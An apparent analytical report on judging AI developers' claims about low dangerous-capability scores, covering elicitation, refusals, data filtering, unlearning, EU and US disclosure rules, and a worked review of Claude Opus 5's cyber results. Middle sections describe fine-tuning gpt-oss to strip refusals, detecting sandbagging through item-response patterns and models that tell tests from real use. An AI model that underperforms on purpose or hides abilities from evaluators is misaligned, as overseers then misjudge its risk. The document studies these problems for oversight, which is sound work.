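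A slow rise in score over thousands of fine-tuning examples looks more like learning than like surfacing an ability the model already had. The boundary isn't sharp, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a theory for distinguishing the two. In practice, a developer can give a comparison model the same training and test both models on held-out tasks. If the comparison model improves just as much, the training has taught both models something and the shortfall remains.

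Failure to improve after fine-tuning isn't conclusive either. Greenblatt and Roger warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which testers may not have if the model's hidden ability exceeds their own.

### OpenAI's attempt at an upper estimate

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, its open-weight model, to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, can collect specialised data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing time, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's researchers took this attacker's role and trained the model with the company's own reinforcement learning methods.

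They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its score on a harmless science benchmark. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal datasets. It was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another model plant errors in real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

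The model's scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests. OpenAI attributes this partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater ability. Even with the extra practice, the model remained below the expert baseline on debugging protocols. Taking the most common answer to each question from several copies of the model didn't help.

For cyber, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a terminal and a browser. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps into an attack, it solved nothing without hints. They then tried other methods, such as training it on a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. None added more than four percentage points.

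The small cyber gain is understandable, since the original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser made little difference. The trained model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general problems with long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches.

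Stein-Perlman's list of testing faults also includes models giving up too soon. This counts as a fault in the test if a competent user could fix it, and otherwise as a weakness in the model. OpenAI tried several fixes with very little effect, which makes a real weakness more likely, though it concedes that more elaborate agent software might have helped.

More attempts would have raised the score too. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching open-source code on their own computer could make that many attempts, but on a live system so many failures would probably attract attention.

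OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model didn't reach the High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned model also scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly every internal test.

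The study is good evidence that weak testing hadn't missed a large cyber ability, because several quite different methods failed to find one. It is less convincing as evidence of an upper limit on that ability. The training sets were fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and the researchers didn't train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The results are also from 2025, and an attacker with the same weights can now use better tools.

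The comparison with other models is also uneven. OpenAI didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so it probably underestimated them. Similarly, a reviewer shouldn't compare a fine-tuned model's score with a prediction based on models without that training. If the two match, the extra training may have made up for a real weakness.

### Weighing several pieces of evidence

Since no single check settles the matter, a reviewer needs a way to combine them. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another:

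likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence under explanation A / chance of the evidence under explanation B

The reviewer multiplies the starting odds between the two explanations by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves those odds unchanged, so the evidence doesn't help tell the explanations apart.

Suppose the helpful-only version of the invented cyber model also scored 42%, so refusals aren't the cause. Explanation A is that the testing was weak, and explanation B is that the model is really worse at cyber than predicted. The percentages in this table are illustrative, and in practice the reviewer would have to estimate them.

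| Evidence | Chance if testing was weak | Chance if the weakness is real | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenfold budget halves the shortfall | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| Harmless tasks in the same setup match their prediction | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| An outside team also finds only half the shortfall | 60% | 10% | 6 |

Starting from even odds, the reviewer might multiply the three ratios to get 15 to 1, or a 94% chance that the testing was weak. This would be a mistake if the outside team had also used the tenfold budget. Once the reviewer knows that the larger budget halves the shortfall, the outside team's result is what anyone would expect under either explanation. The correct ratio for the second of two related findings takes the first one as given:

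combined ratio = ratio for the first finding × ratio for the second, given the first

If the outside result has a 90% chance under weak testing and a 75% chance under real weakness, its likelihood ratio drops from 6 to 1.2. The combined odds are then 5 × 0.5 × 1.2, or 3 to 1. Weak testing is still the more likely explanation, at 75%, but the conclusion is much less certain.

Test results in system cards are often not independent. If a developer runs five cyber tests with the same faulty agent software, five low scores are only slightly stronger evidence of a real weakness than one.

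The starting odds matter too. A reviewer who begins by thinking real weakness is four times as likely as weak testing would end up at 3 to 4, or 43%. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about the starting odds, but they can write down their estimates and see where they differ. With more than two explanations, the reviewer gives each one a starting probability, multiplies it by the chance of the evidence under that explanation, and divides each result by the total.

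### Patterns in individual answers

A developer can get more evidence from a test it has already run by looking at which questions the model got wrong. Suppose the developer predicts that a model has a 90% chance of getting each of two easy questions right and a 10% chance for each of two hard ones. The model would score 50% if it got only the easy questions right or only the hard ones right, but under that prediction the first result has about a 66% chance and the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance.

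Item response theory, the branch of educational testing behind the ECI's formula, extends this idea to long tests. It estimates a difficulty and a slope for each question from many models' answers. The usual measure of how well a model's answers fit, the person-fit statistic, compares the logarithm of their probability with its expected value:

person fit = (log-probability of the answers − expected log-probability) / standard deviation

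A strongly negative value means the model's mistakes are in unusual places for its overall ability.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested whether this can expose deliberate underperformance. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, this applied to every question, to one category of harm, or only to questions with a trigger phrase. They flagged a run if its fit was worse than a threshold that 10% of ordinary models also failed. The last two columns convert their results into likelihood ratios for deliberate caution versus ordinary behaviour.

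| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged | Ratio if flagged | Ratio if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 35% | 3.5 | 0.72 |
| One category of harm | 90% | 9 | 0.11 |
| Questions with a trigger phrase | 97% | 9.7 | 0.03 |

Selective underperformance leaves an unusual pattern because the model fails some questions that are much easier than others it passes. A model that underperforms uniformly mostly looks like an ordinary model at a different level of ability. A clean result is therefore good evidence against selective underperformance but hardly any evidence against uniform underperformance. There were only about thirty runs of each type, and the 0.03 figure depends on a single run that the method missed.

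Comparing each model with its own earlier results caught 84% of the cases of uniform underperformance. A new model may have no earlier results, but a score predicted from a general index provides a similar comparison, since a model that underperforms throughout a dangerous-capability test will score below the prediction.

These rates may not carry over to dangerous-capability tests. The benchmark measured whether models refused harmful requests, so the "underperforming" models refused more and were not asked to give wrong answers. They were also following a simple instruction, whereas a model that had learned to imitate a weaker one could produce a much more natural pattern of answers.

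An unusual pattern can also have causes other than sandbagging. Ordinary refusals, filtered facts and a format that the grader can't read would affect some questions more than others. A small budget would tend to cut off the longest tasks, which are often the hardest, so the pattern could still look normal. A tester can use the statistic to find suspicious questions, but someone still has to read the answers.

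### When several causes act at once

Several causes can apply at once, and a developer can give a true explanation that covers only part of the shortfall. Suppose the invented model's standard version declines one task in eight. The developer tests a helpful-only version, which scores 48%, then gives it better tools and a larger budget, and it scores 56%. The 60% prediction comes from models that had the same tools and budget and didn't refuse.

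| Test conditions | Score | Remaining shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version, original setup | 42% | 18 points |
| Helpful-only version, original setup | 48% | 12 points |
| Helpful-only version, better setup | 56% | 4 points |

If the developer had stopped at "the model refused some tasks", it would have explained only 6 points of the 18-point shortfall. Weak testing accounted for another 8. The remaining 4 are half the typical prediction error for this test, so they need no special explanation.

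The split depends on the order of the changes. If the developer had improved the setup first, the standard version would have risen from 42% to 49%, and removing refusals would have added another 7 points, so each cause would get 7 points instead of 8 and 6. The difference is small here, but it grows when both effects are large, so a developer should report the score under each combination of conditions.

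One cause can also hide another. A model that declines a task at the first step uses hardly any of its token budget, so giving it ten times as many tokens won't change its score, even if the original budget was far too small. Anthropic's safeguards cut Opus 4.8's CyberGym score to 1%, and a budget check under those conditions would have been almost useless. The developer should remove refusals first, then repeat the other checks.

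## What a reviewer can verify from published and confidential information

Most of these checks require something that only the developer has, such as a helpful-only version of the model, the test transcripts or the training records. A reader who has only the system card can't run those checks and has to decide how far to believe the developer's explanation. A regulator or auditor may get confidential documents, and an outside tester may get the model itself. Some explanations are easy to confirm at any of these levels of access, but others are hard to confirm even with all the developer's records.

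### Stated, supported and repeated claims

Tencent said it had filtered the training data for its Hy4 model but gave no evidence. Moonshot made a similar claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro and supported it with scores for two versions of the model. Equal scores would have weakened the claim. No outside team has repeated the comparison.

When outsiders rerun an evaluation, their result adds little evidence if the developer picks the model snapshot, supplies the agent software and sets the token limit. A matching score then mainly shows that the developer reported its own result correctly.

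Some statements are too general to explain a shortfall, even if they are true. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic uses the same words, "deduplication and classification", to describe the data cleaning for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. If only one of these models fell short on a biology test, that description couldn't explain why.

### How far a reviewer can check each explanation

The table runs from the explanation that is easiest to check to the one that is hardest.

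| Explanation | Public documents | Confidential documents | Direct access | Disclosure that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Often enough, if the developer counts them | Transcripts confirm the count | Run the helpful-only version | Version used in each test, and scores with and without safeguards |
| Weak testing | Hints about tools, budget and attempts | Logs show faults and tasks cut short | Rerun the test with a better setup | Scores at several budgets, ideally from an outside team |
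| Unlearning | Usually only the developer's word | Scores from before and after | Retrain the model briefly | A record of what the developer unlearned, when, and in which versions |
| Filtering | Usually only the developer's word | Filter categories and removal rates | Training records, since the model gives only hints | Filter categories and paired-model results |
| Domain training | Usually only the developer's word | Task lists and snapshot scores | Training records, since the model gives only hints | Share of training in the domain, snapshot scores and a paired model |
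| Uneven ability | Scores on related tests | Scores on unpublished tests | New tests of the same skill | None |

Refusals are the easiest reason to check because the evidence takes little effort to produce and is safe to publish. The results must be labelled with the exact version tested, though. For example, Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it adds to its products, and the model still refused 84.3% of harmful cyber requests.

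Public documents rarely settle whether the testing was weak. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed about elicitation, such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and the use of five attempts in some weapons-related ones. These details show that a developer put some effort into elicitation, but only rerunning the test with more effort would show how much higher the score would have gone.

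Anyone with the weights can test for unlearning by briefly retraining the model. Filtering is harder to confirm, because a model looks the same whether the developer filtered out a fact or never collected a document containing it. The reviewer needs the data records to tell the difference, and even these show only what the developer removed, not how much the removal lowered the score.

The same problem is worse for domain training. If a developer discloses that 2% of its reinforcement learning tasks involved cybersecurity, that could be a lot or very little, depending on what other developers do and how much the model learned from each task. The figure is more useful alongside the same figure for the previous model, and more useful still with scores from successive snapshots.

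No disclosure can settle whether a model scored below its predicted level because its abilities are uneven, since uneven ability doesn't result from an action that someone could have recorded. A reviewer can only rule out the other causes and look at the model's results on related tests.

Full access to documents also has limits. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often tell tests apart from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. If a model deliberately underperformed, the developer could record every result accurately and still underestimate what the model can do.

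### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Developers can meet these duties by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), but signing the Code is voluntary, and they can show compliance in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or access to a model.

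A developer that signs the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer submits an interim report. The developer can't redact the Model Report unless a national security law requires it to.

The European Commission's text covers refusals and weak testing well. The developer must provide all test results relevant to a risk and explain how it elicited the model, how it scored the tests, and how scores compare across model versions and test settings. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. Bowen and colleagues welcomed a similar comparison in the Code's second draft but warned that later drafts might drop it, though the final version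 kept it.

Under the Code, the developer's testers should also have the model version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, and enough engineering support to fix "software bugs or model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, which is enough time to rerun a test with better tools but not to train a pair of large models.

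Each Model Report has to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from every relevant test. If a model declines a share r of the tasks, the chance that n random samples include at least one refusal is:

chance of seeing a refusal = 1 − (1 − r)^n

If the invented cyber model refused 30% of tasks, which would explain its whole shortfall, five samples would include at least one refusal 83% of the time. If it refused only one task in eight, five samples would include no refusals about half the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 59 would give it a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal if the model refused 5% of tasks.

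The Code requires less detail about training. Developers must give only a high-level description of their training method and data, including how these differ from those of their other models. But they must also describe every safety mitigation they used and its limitations, and the Code lists filtering training data as an example. A developer that filtered out hazardous biology for safety reasons should therefore have told the AI Office. If it omitted the filter from its Model Report and later cited it to explain a low score, the AI Office would have good reason to be sceptical.

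The same reasoning applies to unlearning. The Code doesn't mention it, but a developer that removed hazardous knowledge from its model to make it safer has used a safety mitigation. The developer doesn't have to train a paired model or report scores from every snapshot in either case.

Under the Code, a developer doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators or publish a summary if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one, apart from minor increases, on benchmarks of both general capability and the specific risk. A model with much higher general scores therefore can't qualify, even if its cyber score is low. This is sensible, because that combination of scores needs explaining. But a generally weaker model could qualify partly because a bad test gave it a low score on the specific risk.

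The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summarised Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if disclosed.

A separate rule requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission designed this summary mainly for copyright holders and others with legal rights in the data, rather than for reviewers looking for evidence of filtering. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers all stages of training and requires developers to list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped websites. Developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of data, and the Commission deliberately protects the details of how they select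 data and train models.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the summary covers the removal of illegal content. But papers on dangerous viruses are usually legal, so a developer could remove thousands of them without mentioning it.

The summary could still help with one explanation, that a small model inherited a gap from a larger model that had undergone unlearning. A developer that trained its model on another model's outputs must name the other model in the summary if that model is on the market. A reviewer who suspects an inherited gap would then at least know which model to ask about.

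### What US state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*. Its main reporting duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, which they can do in a system card. The full text of the law is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*.

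Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that, unlike the EU's Model Reports, these reports are public. They can also be much vaguer. A developer could comply with a summary of its cyber results that omits the model version, the number of refusals and the token budget.

The ban on developers making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models may matter more to a reviewer. It exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Falsely claiming to have filtered out weapons material would arguably break this rule, but an honest but mistaken claim that the filter had worked probably wouldn't. The law therefore gives a reader more reason to believe that the filter exists than that it lowered the score.

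The table compares what the European and Californian rules require. Under the European rules, the developer reports to the AI Office and not to the public.

| Disclosure | EU Model Report | EU training summary | SB 53 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version used in each test | Required for relevant results | Not covered | Not specified |
| Scores with and without safeguards | Required as a comparison of risks, with scores across settings | Not covered | Not specified |
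| Filter categories | Description of any filter used for safety | Illegal content only | Not specified |
| Paired-model results | Only if the developer has them and they are relevant | Not covered | Not specified |
| Record of unlearning | Description, if used for safety | Not covered | Not specified |
| Share of training in the domain | High-level description only | Exact mix not required | Not specified |
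| Scores from snapshots | Only if relevant to the risk | Not covered | Not specified |

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes both as laws under which developers assess their own models and disclose what they find.

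Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the California and New York laws but adds a compulsory independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither of the other states requires one (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions.

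This could make it much easier to check a claim about filtering or training, but the audit described in McDermott Will & Schulte's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) covers whether the developer substantially complied with the law. A developer could follow every procedure it had promised and still use an agent that gives up too early. The audit would be more useful to a reviewer if the developer's published safety framework made specific promises about testing, such as always running a helpful-only version, because the auditor could then check whether the developer kept them.

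Employees may be a better source than auditors when a claim about training is false, because they know what went into the model. Morrison Foerster reports that the Illinois law gives employees confidential reporting channels and protects them when they raise safety concerns.

### Reporting standards and embedded evaluators

Laws that require a summary of results allow summaries of very different quality. Researchers developed STREAM, a set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, in 2025 because developers had no widely used standard for documenting dangerous-capability tests. A common standard makes omissions easier to spot, but STREAM is voluntary, and a developer can report every detail of a weak test. It is therefore more useful for finding out what testing a developer did than for judging whether that testing was adequate.

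Third-party evaluators embedded in the company could see more. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed Anthropic to embedding them. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

The main advantage for a reviewer would be earlier access. Outside testers usually get a model that is nearly finished, while an embedded evaluator could watch snapshot scores during training, see the developer choose its filter, and record what the developer expected before the tests began. But the pledge to embed evaluators is only a stated claim. Its value depends on whether the evaluators can see training records as well as the model, and whether they can publish a conclusion that the company dislikes.

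Under the EU Code, developers must give certain outside evaluators, who test models after release, free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally can't delay these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. Evaluators who work inside a company would need similar protection, perhaps more, because the company can end the arrangement.

### Why developers withhold details, and some replies

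Developers have good reason to keep some test material secret, because questions about weapons can be hazardous in themselves, as can transcripts in which a helpful-only model answers them. But this is a weak argument for withholding the version label, the number of refusals or the token budget, since these details wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

Trade secrets are a stronger reason for withholding details about training. The mix of tasks in post-training helps make one company's model better than another's, and both SB 53 and the EU's training summary protect such information. A developer can often give a ratio instead of an amount. For example, it could say that the share of cyber tasks was half that of the previous model, which would be useful to a reviewer without revealing the full mix to competitors. The developer would reveal even less by reporting only how the change affected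 a paired model's score.

Developers may also worry that publishing details of a filter would help attackers, for example by revealing which papers to put in the prompt or use for fine-tuning. This worry seems fairly weak for broad subjects, because anyone with access to the model can find its gaps by asking questions. It is stronger for the exact search terms and thresholds, which would help someone write hazardous documents that get through the next filter. A developer can keep those private and still publish the subjects and the share of documents removed.

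Reviewers can check most of the rest confidentially. Bowen and colleagues propose that developers give approved government bodies their scores from before and after mitigations. If details are too dangerous to publish, the public would at least learn whether the model crossed a given threshold. SB 53 has a weaker version of this idea. A developer that redacts a public document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years, so that someone with legal authority could check it after an incident.

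When the evidence is confidential, everyone else has to trust the reviewer, who may be short of time or expertise. "An independent body reviewed our tests" is a weak endorsement, because the body may only have read the report. A reviewer who can't publish the evidence should say which explanation for the low score they checked, whether they saw transcripts or training records, and whether they reran anything.

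### Explanations recorded before the test

Likelihood ratios give a rough idea of how much more convincing an explanation is if the developer recorded it before testing. Suppose a developer plans ten tests and records beforehand that its training choices should make the model fall furthest short on two particular ones. There are 45 ways to choose two tests from ten, so a random guess would be right only 2.2% of the time. If the prediction had a 60% chance of coming true under the developer's explanation, its success would favor that explanation over chance by a likelihood ratio of 60 / 2.2, or about 27.

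A vaguer prediction is weaker evidence. If the developer had named five tests, the two largest shortfalls would both be among them 22% of the time by chance. Even if the explanation made this outcome 90% likely, the ratio of 90% to 22% would be only about 4. An explanation made up after the scores arrive has a ratio close to 1, because the developer could have found an explanation for whichever two tests had the largest shortfalls.

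A reviewer who initially gave the explanation a 20% chance of being right would raise that to 87% after the precise prediction or 50% after the vague one, and would leave it at 20% after the late story.

These figures assume that every test is equally likely to produce a large shortfall. If the developer's last model was already weak on the same two tests, the result was easy to predict, and the ratio would be much smaller. A developer could also make its prediction come true by testing badly in the domain it named. The record should therefore include the tools, budget and number of attempts, so a reviewer can see whether the developer later changed them.

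Public plans have already helped outsiders notice changes of this kind. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, points out that Anthropic once planned to give models ten attempts at AI research tasks, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily, but later gave them only one. Anthropic also said with Claude Sonnet 3.7 that it no longer considered a particular biology test valid for ruling out danger, then reported Claude 4's scores on the test without repeating the warning. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both changes, but outsiders would not have known to ask about them without the earlier statements.

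Stein-Perlman's broader complaint is that developers usually don't say which results would change their minds. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring each Model Report to state the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's safety argument would no longer hold. But the developer writes the report after seeing the scores, so the requirement does little to prevent convenient explanations of them.

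The Code also requires each Model Report to describe, at a high level, how the developer intends to develop the model over the next six months, how later models may differ in capability, and which new safety mitigations it plans for them. A developer that intends to suppress cyber skills in its next model should already have mentioned this in the report on its current one. If the next model scores low on cyber tests and the developer attributes this to training, the AI Office can check whether the earlier report mentioned the plan.

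A developer that wants to keep its predictions private can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document that would change if anyone altered the document. An auditor who is later shown the document can confirm that it matches the hash. The developer should also disclose how many predictions it recorded, because otherwise it could record several contradictory ones and reveal only the one that came true.

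### Questions for the developer

A reviewer who can ask only a few questions should start with those whose answers rule out the most explanations. The order below puts questions about the test before questions about training, because information about training can't make a score valid if the test didn't measure the model's ability.

1. Which version of the model produced this score, which safeguards were on, and how many tasks did it decline?
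2. What did a helpful-only version score on the same test, and how often did it still refuse?
3. How much did the shortfall shrink with better tools, a larger budget and more attempts, and has an outside team repeated the test with its own setup?
4. Did you try to unlearn anything in this domain, and what did the model score before unlearning, after it, and after brief retraining on separate facts?
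5. Which subjects did you filter from the pretraining data, and how did otherwise identical models score with and without the filter?
6. How did the share of training in this domain differ from the previous model's, and how did scores change across snapshots?
7. Which of these explanations did you record before testing, and who holds the dated copy?
8. If none of them applies, which other tests show the same weakness?

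## A worked review of the cyber scores of Claude Opus 5

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, roughly matches Claude Mythos 5 on general benchmarks but is much worse at exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic writes in the system card that Opus 5 was "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". Readers can test much of that explanation using only public documents.

Each finding below gets one of four labels. It is "confirmed" if an outside team has checked it, "supported" if Anthropic published evidence that could have contradicted it, "merely stated" if there is only Anthropic's word for it, and "undisclosed" if Anthropic has said nothing about it.

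Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have similar general scores. Anthropic gives Opus 5 an AECI of 162.1, with a 95% interval of 158.0 to 167.3, and Mythos 5 an AECI of 161.3. For individual benchmarks, it mostly compares Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Opus 5 scored 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro, against 80% for Fable 5, and 70.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, against 66.1% for Fable 5.

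The comparison on FrontierBench, a set of hard command-line tasks, makes Opus 5 look stronger relative to Fable 5 than it is. In Anthropic's own run, Fable 5's classifiers sent flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 in 26% of trials. The AECI is therefore a better starting point than the benchmark table, and it implies that Opus 5 should do about as well as Mythos 5 on cyber tests.

### Estimating the shortfall

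The table includes one new test, CyScenarioBench, in which a model plans and carries out multi-stage attacks on simulated networks. The security company Irregular built it, and Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any score | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 98% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 0.5% | 24.1% | 32.2% | 91% |
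| ExploitBench, capabilities out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| Firefox, at least half credit | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Firefox, working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 56% |
| CyScenarioBench | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 45% |

The last column shows how far Opus 5 got from Opus 4.8's level to Mythos 5's, measured in the logarithm of the odds of success (log-odds), which rises in a straight line with the index:

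distance covered = (log-odds of Opus 5 − log-odds of Opus 4.8) / (log-odds of Mythos 5 − log-odds of Opus 4.8)

For working Firefox exploits, the log-odds are −2.34 for Opus 4.8, 0.10 for Opus 5 and 2.03 for Mythos 5. Opus 5 covered 2.43 of the 4.37 units between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, or 56%. Based on its AECI, it should have scored slightly above Mythos 5.

If Opus 5 is exactly as capable as Mythos 5, its predicted Firefox score is 88%. If we take its 0.8-point AECI lead literally, the prediction rises to 93%, so its actual score is 36 to 41 percentage points lower than predicted. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on every measure, but its gain on Firefox was only a little over half of what we would predict from its general improvement.

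These figures aren't enough for a full prediction. A test's curve has two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope, so it can pass exactly through any two models' scores. That leaves no error from which a reviewer could calculate a typical prediction error or a standardised residual. Opus 4.8's AECI of 155.5 also comes from an earlier fit of the index, and refitting changes the values. By September, Anthropic had lowered Mythos 5's AECI to 159.46 and Opus 5's to 160.73.

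No single AECI value fits both the Firefox and OSS-Fuzz results. The uncertainty in Opus 5's AECI is large enough to explain the whole Firefox gap, since a model 56% of the way from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 would have an AECI of 158.7, which is inside Opus 5's interval. But at that AECI, Opus 5 should have scored on only about 64% of OSS-Fuzz targets, and it scored on 79.4%.

Comparing Opus 5 with other models helps a little. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit in 70.8% of Firefox trials with an AECI of 158.3, so Opus 5 also fell short of a model with a lower index. Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, produced full exploits in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs, according to Anthropic. A line through the two newer Mythos models predicts about 176 such runs for Opus 5, which had 99. By that estimate, the ExploitBench shortfall is 19 percentage points instead of 8.

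All three comparison models belong to the Mythos family, though, which may be unusually good at cyber. Epoch AI notes that some sceptics dispute this because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

### Ordinary variation

The gap in working Firefox exploits is too large to be ordinary sampling noise. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131, a difference of 9.6 standard errors. The gap would still be 4.3 standard errors if all five attempts at each type of crash always succeeded or failed together.

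The evidence for the other gaps is weaker. The difference of 33 full exploits on ExploitBench is 2.6 standard errors by the simple formula, but the runs cover only 41 flaws, and the same worst-case assumption reduces the difference to 0.8 standard errors. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5 took full control of 13 targets and Opus 5 took full control of four. Two equally good models would split 17 successes at least that unevenly about one time in twenty. CyScenarioBench has too few challenges for a 13-point gap to be strong evidence of a difference.

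The small differences in finding flaws are well within noise. The Firefox result is the main one that needs explaining, and the other exploit scores give it some support.

### Versions, safeguards and refusals

Anthropic says it switched off its production safeguards for all five of its cyber tests. The scores support this, because classifiers cut Opus 4.8's Firefox score to zero, and Opus 5 would hardly have written 131 working exploits with similar classifiers running.

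The model's own refusals could have lowered its cyber scores. Anthropic ran the biology tests on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score. It mentions no helpful-only version for the cyber tests, and it doesn't report how often Opus 5 declined a task.

That omission matters because a model that found the flaw and then declined to weaponise it would produce the pattern in the table. In 87 Firefox trials, Opus 5 gained control of a processor register but didn't finish the exploit, while Mythos 5 did this in only four. Opus 5 completed 90 fewer exploits than Mythos 5, and its 83 extra stalled trials account for most of that gap.

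Widespread refusal still seems unlikely, though only a count of refusals could confirm or rule it out. Opus 5 finished 131 exploits in the same test, and it would be odd for it to refuse so many nearly identical requests while completing the rest. On ExploitBench, prompting it to continue raised its average from 9.62 to 10.14 capabilities, about the same gain as Opus 4.8's.

### Filtering and unlearning

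Anthropic describes its data cleaning for Opus 5 with the usual phrase, "deduplication and classification". It has not disclosed whether it filtered out any cyber material. A filter that removed guides to exploit development but left ordinary code would fit the scores fairly well.

The card contains no claim of unlearning either, and the results make unlearning an unlikely explanation. In experiments, the methods that removed cyber knowledge lowered scores to near the level of guessing, whereas Opus 5 achieved 99 full exploits on ExploitBench, up from two for Opus 4.8.

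### The claim about cyber training

Anthropic writes that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and that any cyber skill the model has probably comes from general improvement. That accounts for the skill Opus 5 has, but it explains the shortfall only if Mythos 5 had more cyber practice. Anthropic doesn't compare the two models' training in the card.

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents the gap in exploit development as a deliberate result of avoiding offensive cyber training. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the gap partly to that choice but suspects that model size also matters, because larger models seem to gain most on the hardest tasks.

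Anthropic stated the claim without publishing supporting evidence, such as the share of training tasks, snapshot scores or a paired model. It had used almost the same wording about Sonnet 5, whose large drop on CyberGym didn't fit a general lack of cyber training. The Opus 5 card leaves out CyberGym because Anthropic considers it saturated, so readers can't tell whether Opus 5 had a similar drop.

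Suppose neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 had targeted cyber training. A line through their scores then gives a rough estimate of what a model would score from general ability alone. At Mythos 5's AECI, the line predicts working Firefox exploits in 45% of trials. Mythos 5 produced them in 88%, as if training had added about 6 points to its AECI. For finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz, the same calculation gives about 1 point. One would expect this difference if Mythos 5 had practised writing exploits in particular.

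But the bonus for full exploits on ExploitBench is only about 1.4 points. ExploitBench and the Firefox test both involve attacking a browser's JavaScript engine, so broad practice at writing exploits should help with both. Either Mythos 5 practised something close to the Firefox task, or the tests differ in a way that hurts Opus 5. One difference is that ExploitBench supplies the patch for the flaw, while in the Firefox test the model must work out which crashes are worth pursuing.

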